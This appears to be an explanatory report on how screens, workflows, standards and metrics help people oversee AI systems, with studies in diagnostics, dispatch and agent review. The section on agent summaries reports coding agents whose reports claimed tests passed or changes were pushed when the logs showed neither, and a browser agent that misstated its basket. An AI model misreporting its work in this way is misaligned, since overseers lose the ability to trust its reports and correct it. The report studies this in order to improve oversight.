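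Hawley looks instead to organisations that have unusually few accidents despite dangerous work, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff remain wary even when everything is going well, and their leaders support this. Studying only successful organisations can't establish that their culture makes them safe. That culture is also hard to copy, and several of these groups had to build a subculture that put them at odds with their parent organisation. Patriot units had made some progress by the time Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army now accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught trainees to question how it classified targets. But training was still too short, and the Army still routinely moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

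## Screens and workflows meant to keep reviewers thinking

When reviewers have the authority, time and information to disagree with a system, the screen can affect whether they work out an answer for themselves or accept the system's. A better screen would not have given the Polish clerks permission to change a profile.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is a workflow step that makes people reason for themselves, such as recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. Designers hope that people who already have an answer will treat the AI's as a second opinion rather than a starting point.

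*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three screen designs meant to keep people thinking, in an online experiment that analyzed data from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of the three designs, which required them to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

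| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, although people with no AI still did far better. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%, judging from the averages. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

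People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a manager who lets reviewers choose their favourite screen could easily end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

### When the AI gets worse and nobody notices

The AI in that experiment was equally reliable throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a medical AI deteriorates. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the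 researchers had set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, but in later blocks they did better than the AI and worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing the AI's recommendations. The judge-first group's unaided judgements did not become significantly less accurate over the session, so harder recordings don't explain the decline.

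Judging first did not help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. There were only two possible answers, so being right meant rejecting the recommendation. People who had just made their own judgement still ended up agreeing with the AI on almost half of the recordings.

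Only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, reported the AI's decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers fell although the answers were about as accurate as before. The drop in confidence was significant by the third block, while the drop in trust in the AI was not significant until the fourth. Self-doubt was fairly reasonable because the trials included no feedback. Participants who disagreed with the AI more and more often could not tell whether they or the AI was getting worse, and the only figure they had was the AI's 96%.

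However, the evidence that confidence fell faster than trust is weak, and the researchers call this interpretation tentative. Over the whole session, confidence in final answers fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37, both on five-point scales. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth, so the confidence averages are more precise, and a fall of the same size would reach statistical significance sooner for confidence than for trust.

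In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they cannot say how much of the final drop came from the mismatch and how much from the AI's wrong advice. The judge-first group's unaided answers stayed accurate with the same mismatched recordings, which suggests the advice mattered more. Reliability also always fell in the same order, and probably much faster than it would in a hospital. Participants had no patient to examine and no competing work. With 24 people in each group, the finding that judging first made things worse needs replication, but the experiment gives no sign that it helped.

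This is hard to reconcile with the data from Berger and colleagues, in which people who disagreed with a wrong AI kept their own answer 80% of the time. A plausible explanation is that forcing makes people look at the evidence, which is enough when the evidence is plain. Anyone who looks properly at a photograph of a meal can see the bread. A faint heart murmur is more ambiguous, and a doctor who thinks they heard one also needs a reason to trust their own hearing over a system with high reported accuracy.

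Cognitive forcing can also be a question about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumption group accepted fewer faulty plans than the what-if group, but not significantly fewer than the control group. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful.

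In the study's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was instead less accurate than the control group. The model also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence on whether such questions are better than none.

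### Explanations that help people check or merely persuade

An explanation helps a reviewer if checking it is easier than working out the answer from scratch. If a system reports "pneumonia, because of the cloudy patch at the base of the left lung", a doctor can look for the patch and will notice the mistake if there isn't one. If the reason given is that "the overall pattern resembles earlier cases", the doctor has nothing to check, but the explanation may still make the diagnosis sound well founded.

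An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. In the meal experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrate was missing from that list, but few of the people who saw the AI's suggestion from the start found the right ingredient.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

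| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed, when the explanation was wrong too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the model's errors. Their data support this only in comparison with the list format, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or just the answer. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it answered that way. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4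 got right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison leaves out many cases, so it could have missed a real effect.

The harm from the list is more striking because doctors traditionally draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. However, GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, so the format may not explain the whole gap between 80% and 30%. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those it assisted.

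### Showing confidence, limits and raw data

A confidence score is supposed to show reviewers which answers to check most carefully. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. It also has to be noticeably lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a screen that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw it did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A single experiment with a simulated AI isn't conclusive, but there is better evidence for using confidence scores to decide which cases go to a person, as in the fact-checking task described earlier, than for displaying them.

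Confidence scores can also fail to reveal malfunctions. A model that receives readings from a loose sensor may give a useless answer a high score. An accuracy figure from validation, like the 96% in the heart-sound experiment, describes the system at the time of testing. A hospital could instead show accuracy on recent cases with known outcomes, together with the date, although many diagnoses have outcomes that aren't known for months. It could also list information the system lacked, such as a scan in another hospital's records.

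Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, proposes transparency as a remedy for the lumberjack effect. He argues that transparency may offer a "free lunch" because it need not reduce the benefits of automation when it works. Transparency includes both explanations and a clear display of the raw data that the automation uses.

His evidence comes from experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati on 48 people with air traffic control experience. An automatic aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. It worked perfectly for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had only the usual radar display, which shows aircraft from above. The other half also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes. The side view slightly improved performance while the aid worked and greatly reduced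 the harm to performance when the aid first failed. It also improved situation awareness.

This is encouraging, but the side view gave controllers the altitude information they needed to judge the aid's recommendation, not an explanation of it. They could presumably have used that information without any automation. The result therefore supports displaying the underlying evidence more than it supports explanations in general. Wickens also notes that the experiments did not test failures at a lower degree of automation, so the full test of his claim "remains to be done".

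### Summaries, logs and independent evidence for agents

An agent's reviewer often has to judge a long piece of work from the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the automatic logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11. This shows how little of the process a reader can check from the report, though the figure alone is not a criticism, because any summary has to leave most things out.

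More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Reports matched the log when agents did what they had said they would do. The measure is crude because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Still, someone who approved a plan and then reads the report could easily miss that the agent did something else.

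Some reports also stated results the log did not support. One said "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. The researchers could not establish how common this is, because the language model they used to check claims agreed poorly with a human checker and was too lenient towards the agents.

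Raw logs are more complete but hard to use. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool for finding faults in coding agents. It notes that a log runs prompts, responses and tool output together in one long sequence, with many repeated instructions. The tool instead gives developers an overview they can expand and shows the code as it stood at different points. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done when they used a purpose-built display, compared with 145 seconds with a standard one. Those questions mostly involved looking things up, though, so the result doesn't show whether the display helps people notice that something is wrong.

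In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) directly examined whether people notice errors made by an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, which listed each step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it could not find it, and only three of the participants noticed.

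Another participant had asked for a pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained two. The log was the agent's own description of its actions, while the basket was independent evidence. For a coding agent, independent evidence would include the changed files and the test program's own output.

The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary linked statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick for each one met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. They took almost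 nine minutes per task with the specification and six and a half with the other two. The study used different tasks for each format, so the comparison is rough.

People who missed errors often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since a sensible sequence of steps can include a step that was done badly. But people also felt lost when the specification separated the evidence from the sequence of steps.

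In the third study, researchers tested a new interface that combined requirements and assumptions with easier access to the details. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence suggests that a clearer screen can make people feel they have checked more than they have.

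Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose displaying the plan, the log and the report together. The screen would show which planned steps the agent carried out and which actions it had never planned. It would also link each claimed result to the action that verified it, so it could flag "All tests pass" if no test had run. They did not try this on users. The design looks promising because it directs reviewers to specific discrepancies, which they are more likely to miss if they rely on a general impression that the work seems fine.

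### Three months with an oversight screen

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while real oversight can go on for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor had to review at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant each week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers used action research, meaning they studied the work, changed it in response to what they learned, and then observed the effects.

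After six weeks, the tutors called the reviewing boring and repetitive, and doubted that their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose conversations by features such as length.
- A shared page let them discuss interesting cases with each other.
- An inbox gave them comments on their feedback.
- A button saved conversations for later.
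- A message function let them write to students.
- The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback.

Tutors most valued the filter, which let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and the shared page, which gave them a sense of community. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. However, they still found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback mattered, since one revision in three months was too little to show them. They had also been giving contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. A screen can reveal these disagreements, but someone in charge of the course has to decide who is right.

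The study did not measure whether tutors caught more mistakes, and it covered only eight people, who had the new features for about three weeks. It is useful because it shows what wears reviewers down over time, which hour-long experiments can't do. One of its suggestions has a drawback. Tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but the more they take their ideas of a good answer from the assistant, the less independently they can judge its work.

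### Redesigning a screen for benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check whether claimants earn less than €1,600 a month. One claimant's payroll record shows €2,100 for March. Of this, €700 is back pay, which the agency's rules count towards earlier months, so the correct figure is €1,400 and the claimant qualifies. The software does not recognise back pay and recommends refusal.

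The current screen displays "REFUSE: 94% confidence" in a red banner, above a fluent paragraph about the income limit. The payslips are behind a tab. The reviewer can accept with one click, but overriding the recommendation requires a written report. A reviewer in a hurry will probably click "Accept". A better screen might make these changes:

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The payslips open first, and the reviewer enters the March income before seeing the recommendation | Anchoring on "refuse" and never opening the payslips |
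| The screen then puts the reviewer's €1,400 beside the software's €2,100, with the source of each | Abandoning a correct judgement because the software seems more authoritative |
| A list of requirements and assumptions, including "all pay received in March counts as March income", replaces the paragraph | Accepting a wrong answer because the explanation sounds reasonable |
| A note that payroll records don't separate back pay replaces "94% confidence" | Taking reassurance from a score that can't reflect missing information |
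| Approving, refusing and asking for more information all take the same number of steps | Letting errors stand because disagreeing takes longer |
| Reviewers learn the results of appeals against their decisions | Not knowing which mistakes they miss or whether their work matters |
| The team leader sees how often reviewers' first judgements differ from the software's | A gradual decline in the software that no individual notices |

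The reviewer enters an amount instead of a verdict because an amount is easier to defend. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could compare only their "normal" with the AI's "abnormal". Here, the reviewer can look on the payslip for something specific that explains the €700 gap. That should make reviewers less likely to abandon their first judgement, though nobody has tested this. The note about back pay is a temporary measure, and an agency that knows about the problem should fix the software.

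The team leader's display uses information that individual reviewers can't see. Suppose reviewers' first judgements about eligibility are right 90% of the time, the software is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 14% of claims. If the software's accuracy drops to 80%, they will disagree on 26%. A reviewer might not notice the change over a week, but it would be obvious on a chart.

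All this takes time. Suppose a reviewer gets 12 claims an hour and spends three minutes on each, or 36 minutes in total. If working out the income adds two minutes to every claim, the work fills the whole hour and the queue will keep growing. The agency could require the extra step only when the software recommends refusal, which it does for a quarter of claims. The work would then take 42 minutes, but reviewers would soon learn that the step appears only when the software recommends refusal, so the recommendation would no longer be hidden. To prevent this, the agency could also require the step for three randomly chosen recommended approvals an hour, so that half the claims with the step would be recommended approvals. The work would then take 48 minutes. By the queueing formula used earlier, with v equal to 1, the average wait before review would rise from 4.5 minutes to 16, which hardly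 matters to someone who expects a decision in days.

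## How to design and test the human part of the system

The design of a new screen, like the one for benefit claims, is based on reasonable guesses until someone watches reviewers use it. To base it on evidence, human factors engineers study the work, list the mistakes people could make, change the design, test it, and check it again once it is in use.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI ranking tool at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. The software predicted each patient's risk from the nurses' notes and the answers to scripted questions, and marked the patient at highest risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls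 and decided where to send the ambulance. Suppose a company wants to develop and sell a similar tool.

### From watching the work to a list of use errors

The company's engineers begin by watching dispatchers and asking why they do what they do. In the Swedish centres, two or three nurses answer calls and one person dispatches ambulances, day and night. An observer would soon notice that dispatchers consider more than medical risk. One patient may be much closer to the free ambulance, another may be lying outdoors in the cold, and a third may already have a nurse beside them. The Swedish tool ranked patients by medical risk, so dispatchers left such cases out of the trial, but a product in daily use has to handle them.

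The engineers also look for problems with similar products. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The software processed only 75% of calls because of downtime. A dispatcher who relies on such a tool needs to know when it isn't running. The engineers finish this first step by writing a description of the users, their workplace, the equipment around them and the known problems.

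Next comes task analysis, in which the engineers break the job into small tasks and ask how someone could get each one wrong. FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. The product is a list of tasks, use errors and harms, to which the engineers later add design changes:

| Task | Foreseeable use error | Possible harm | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
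| Select the waiting patients | Leaves out a patient whose form is incomplete | The sickest patient never enters the ranking | List every waiting patient and label those the tool cannot rank |
| Read the mark | Takes its colour to mean how ill the patient is | A seriously ill patient waits | State the model's confidence in words |
| Weigh the suggestion | Follows it although the other patient is outdoors in the cold | Hypothermia | Ask about dangers at the scene before showing the ranking |
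| Act on the ranking | Uses a ranking made before the patient's second call | A patient who has got worse waits | Remove the ranking when new information arrives |
| Notice a breakdown | Takes a missing mark to mean that the patients are equally ill | A delay for the sicker patient | Display "ranking unavailable" |

The second row is based on the Swedish tool, whose mark was red when the model's confidence in its ranking was high and orange when it was not. In a dispatch centre, red could easily suggest a patient close to death. Perhaps none of the Swedish dispatchers misread the mark, but a designer would want to check.

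FDA recommends that companies decide what to fix first by the severity of each harm, rather than by the usual method of multiplying its probability by its severity, because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine.

### Changing the design and testing early versions

FDA prefers to fix a problem with a design that makes the error impossible or unlikely, such as one that removes the ranking when it is out of date. The next best fix is a protective measure, such as a warning. Written instructions and training come last, because the manual may not be at hand when someone needs it and people forget what they learned. This step produces a revised design and a record of which risk each change addresses.

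The engineers then try out early versions, which can be as simple as drawings of the screen. A few dispatchers work through invented situations and say what they are thinking. The company can use its own employees at this stage, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. The engineers come away with a list of confusing features and of use errors that nobody had foreseen. Changes are still easy to make, so they revise the design and test it again.

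Early tests can also make a design look better than it is. Participants may be unusually well trained or careful, and a dispatcher who explains every step aloud watches the screen more closely than anyone would on a busy night.

### Validation with representative users

The last test before release uses the finished design, the final instructions and the training that customers will get. Participants must be typical users, not the developer's employees. They work without help and without thinking aloud, in conditions close to real ones, which for dispatchers would mean ringing phones and several incidents at once. FDA wants a gap of an hour to a day or more between training and testing, because people forget. The test covers every critical task, including rare ones where a mistake could do serious harm. For an AI tool, the test should include situations in which the tool ranks patients wrongly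 or stops working.

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, which means at least 30 if both dispatchers and nurses use the screen. For this number, FDA drew on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner in which 60 people used one piece of software. Samples of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average, and every sample found at least 90%. Samples of five users found 86% on average, but one of them found only 55%.

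A test with 15 people will probably reveal a confusing button, but it can't show that a mistake is rare. If 5% of dispatchers would make a particular error, there is only a 54% chance that a group of 15 includes at least one of them. Even if all 15 get a task right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The FDA accepts this limitation because it treats validation mainly as a way to find the causes of errors, not to measure how often they occur.

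After an error, the engineers ask the participant what happened. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people start flushing an infusion line that is still attached to the patient. Through interviews, the engineers trace the error to a confusing menu, which had also puzzled two people who did the task correctly. The company redesigns the menu and tests it again. Promising extra training would not be enough unless the company also showed that the training worked. After validation, the company reports every serious error and near miss, its cause, and the risk that remains.

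### Monitoring in service

The Swedish team worried that its model would get worse as the mix of patients or how nurses wrote notes changed, so a committee compared the risk scores with how ill the patients turned out to be. Early in the trial, the committee suspected a decline, and the team retrained the model on newer data. It retrained the model again when the second centre joined.

That kind of monitoring can detect a failing model, but it doesn't show whether people are still reviewing the model's output well. The company would also need to track whether dispatchers still reject bad rankings and ask the nurses, and whether they have invented workarounds. This step produces regular measurements, with limits agreed in advance that trigger an investigation.

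### The standards and their recent revisions

Several standards describe this process, but none of the main ones is specific to AI. ISO 9241-210, the general standard on human-centred design, sets out four activities: understanding the context of use, specifying what users need, producing designs and evaluating them. It doesn't cover safety in detail, so the maker of a dispatch tool would need more than this standard. ISO confirmed it unchanged in 2025 and has since added ISO 9241-222, which organisations can use to assess their own approach (ISO, 2026).

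The medical device standard, IEC 62366-1, was published in 2015 and amended in 2020. BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices* describes a planned companion document on devices that use AI, which will contain guidance but no requirements. DIN's *Medical devices* lists the companion as a committee draft project that began in August 2026.

FDA reissued its human factors guidance the same month. Research Collective, a consultancy, compared the new version with the 2016 one and found that the definitions and documentation advice had changed but the process was largely the same. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff explain a separate document on what a company should send to the agency. That document sorts submissions into three categories, and only the third calls for a full report with validation results.

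FDA gives a change to an algorithm that detects lesions in the gut as an example of its lowest submission category. Because the screen, users and instructions stay the same, the company needs to send only a conclusion and a short summary. This is reasonable for the buttons and menus, but a new algorithm can change the reviewer's task without changing the screen. A better algorithm makes errors rarer, and people tend to catch a smaller share of rare errors. It may also fail on different patients than the old version did, so experienced users would be looking for the old version's mistakes. The category affects only what the company submits, and the company must still manage these risks.

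The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews staffing, procedures and training as well as equipment. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) has twelve elements, which also include monitoring human performance after the plant opens. Revision 3 still appears to be current, because the January 2026 edition of the commission's screen design guidelines, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines (NUREG-0700, Revision 4)* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), refers to it. The model also calls for integrated system validation, which tests the hardware, software and crew together against performance requirements (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3*). A dispatch centre that borrowed this approach would have to check whether one dispatcher is enough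 at night, which it might never do if it tested only the screen.

### Putting a number on human error

Engineers in nuclear power, rail and other hazardous industries also estimate how often people will make mistakes, which they call human reliability analysis. One common method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985. The analyst chooses the closest of nine types of task, each with a base error rate, and then multiplies the rate by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

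error probability = base rate × factor for condition 1 × factor for condition 2 × ...

HEART's tables list 38 such conditions with a maximum factor for each. The analyst judges how fully a condition applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and scales the factor accordingly:

factor = (maximum − 1) × share that applies + 1

Suppose a dispatcher has to notice that the tool has ranked two patients wrongly. The analyst treats this as following a procedure with some checking, for which the base rate is 0.003, and decides that two conditions apply:

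| Condition | Maximum factor | Share that applies | Factor used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Weak signal (the error is hard to see) | 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 5 × 2.8 = 0.042, or about one failure in 24 attempts.

This figure is less precise than it looks. If the analyst had judged the shares to be 0.6 and 0.4, the result would have been 0.097, and shares of 0.2 and 0.1 would have given 0.017. The choice of task type matters even more. Comparing two patients from incomplete notes is arguably closer to a "complex task" than to a procedure. HEART's base rate for complex tasks is 0.16, and multiplying it by the same factors gives 2.24, which analysts would cap at 1 because a probability can't be higher.

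For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell worked with Williams, who had devised the method, to check the factors against newer research. They searched about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases only because they found no new evidence against them. They think the conditions affect performance but are less certain about the size of the effects. They also added distraction, with a factor of up to 4, and time of day, with a factor of up to 2.4 and the worst performance at about 3 a.m. Applying the full time-of-day factor raises the dispatcher's estimated error probability from 0.042 to 0.10.

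These factors don't account for the influence an AI's answer has on the person reviewing it. Suppose the tool is wrong 5% of the time. If dispatchers miss 4.2% of its errors, about 2 bad rankings in 1,000 decisions get through. But in many of the experiments described earlier, people followed between a quarter and three-quarters of wrong suggestions. If dispatchers followed half, 25 in 1,000 would get through, about 12 times as many. Cases that are hard for the tool may also be hard for the dispatcher, so it isn't safe to multiply average error rates as if the two failed independently.

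HEART is more useful for comparing designs. If a second dispatcher reduced the time shortage from 0.4 to 0.2 of its maximum, the estimate would fall from 0.042 to 0.025. Even if both figures were badly wrong, the analyst could still be right that time pressure is worth reducing first. To find out how many errors dispatchers actually miss, the company has to test them with deliberate errors.

### Seeded errors

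Airport software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a technique known as threat image projection. The screener finds out straight away whether they caught it. This gives the airport a detection rate and screeners practice with items they would otherwise almost never see.

A detection rate from a handful of seeded errors is very imprecise. A reviewer who catches 80% of them could have any of these ranges for their true rate:

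| Errors seeded | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

With ten seeded errors, a manager can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from one who misses half. At one seeded error per shift, testing a reviewer on 200 would take about a year of work, and the reviewer or the software may change during that time. Pooling results across a team gives an estimate of the team's performance sooner, but doesn't show how well each reviewer performs.

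People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so a manager who seeds enough errors per shift to get a precise figure may measure vigilance that would disappear without the seeding. One answer is to keep seeding permanently. The measured catch rate then describes the actual working conditions, and the extra vigilance is a benefit.

The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Engineers can copy known failures, but reviewers may do much worse on failures nobody has thought of. The manager should also record false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything will catch every seeded error.

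Planting fake cases to test staff is harder in emergency dispatch than in luggage screening. A bag can wait while the screener learns that the gun was fake, but an invented patient could delay an ambulance for a real one. A dispatch centre would do better to test dispatchers in a simulator, using recorded calls with known outcomes. They would know they were being tested, though, so they would probably perform better than they do in their ordinary work.

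### Other measures and how they mislead

Managers can learn little from overrides until someone works out which were correct. Suppose a tool picks the sicker of two patients in 700 of 1,000 decisions, and dispatchers override it 150 times, a rate of 15%. If 90 of those overrides correct a mistake and 60 introduce one, the number of correct decisions rises to 730. At the same override rate, it falls to 630 if only 40 correct a mistake and 110 introduce one.

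Sorting overrides in this way requires a reliable record of the right decision. The Swedish team used the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded on arrival, which are fairly objective and which the model had not been trained to predict. But a patient who waits longer has more time to get worse, so a sensible decision can look wrong afterwards. Many jobs lack even an imperfect measure like this, because a recruiter, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

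Review time is easy to record, but it doesn't reliably show how carefully someone reviewed a case. A short review may mean that the reviewer is skilled, that the case was simple or that nobody read it, and a long one may mean that the reviewer thought carefully or took a break. Extreme values, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, are more informative. But if managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave the case open until that time has passed.

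To measure situation awareness, researchers often pause a simulation, blank the screen and ask questions, such as asking a dispatcher which patient has waited longest. This partly tests memory, and a dispatcher may understand the situation well without memorising details that are always on the screen. People who expect questions may also study the display more than usual. Researchers can instead leave the screen on and time the answers, but then the dispatcher can learn from each question where to look.

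The usual tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low score may mean that the design is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. People also rate their workload afterwards, from memory, and compare it with the workload they are used to.

Several measures together are more informative than any one alone. When reviews get faster, for example, people have probably become more skilled if they still catch as many seeded errors. If they catch fewer and their workload ratings also fall, they have probably stopped checking.

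### Surveillance and gaming

All of these measures involve watching people at work, and people change what they do when a score affects their job. Screeners can learn to recognise inserted images by their odd edges, or warn one another that a test is under way. Dispatchers who lose marks for incorrect overrides may stop overriding, even when they have good reason to override. Workers who expect punishment will hide their workarounds, which are some of the most useful information an engineer can get.

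It seems sensible to agree the rules with staff beforehand, report most results by team, and never discipline anyone for a single missed test. The manager could also keep the data used to improve the system separate from the data used to assess individuals. However, a manager who sees only team results may take longer to notice one reviewer who approves everything.

### The AI alone, the person alone and both together

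Good scores on these measures can't replace comparing how the person and the AI perform together with how each performs alone. Evidence from such comparisons is scarce in dispatch. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* includes five studies of dispatch support, only one of which was a prospective randomised trial.

In the Copenhagen trial, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Among the calls where the software correctly detected an arrest, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when the system hid it. That difference could be due to chance, and dispatchers were no faster with the alert.

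The alerts could help only a little, because dispatchers recognised most of these arrests without them. Even so, dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests for which a correct alert was on the screen. More than 80% of the alerts in the trial were false, which may be why dispatchers gave them little weight. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but required 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A test of the software alone would have shown that it could find more arrests, but not that dispatchers would fail to act on its alerts.

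The Swedish results were more encouraging. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sicker patient 68.3% of the time when they saw the ranking and 62.5% of the time when they did not, or about one extra correct decision in every 17. The result is only just statistically significant (the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63), and the team stopped before reaching its target of 1,500 situations. The team also counted a decision as correct when the patients were equally ill, which raises both percentages.

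The trial had no group in which the software decided alone. Before the trial, Spangler and colleagues estimated from simulated pairs of patients that the model alone would be right 70.3% of the time. If so, dispatchers with the tool did no better than the tool would have done without them. But the simulated pairs were selected at random, so they may have been easier or harder than the real ones. The dispatchers had also already removed every case in which distance or danger at the scene mattered. A person's knowledge is most likely to improve on the ranking in those cases, so the trial can't show that the dispatcher is unnecessary.

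### A template for documenting oversight

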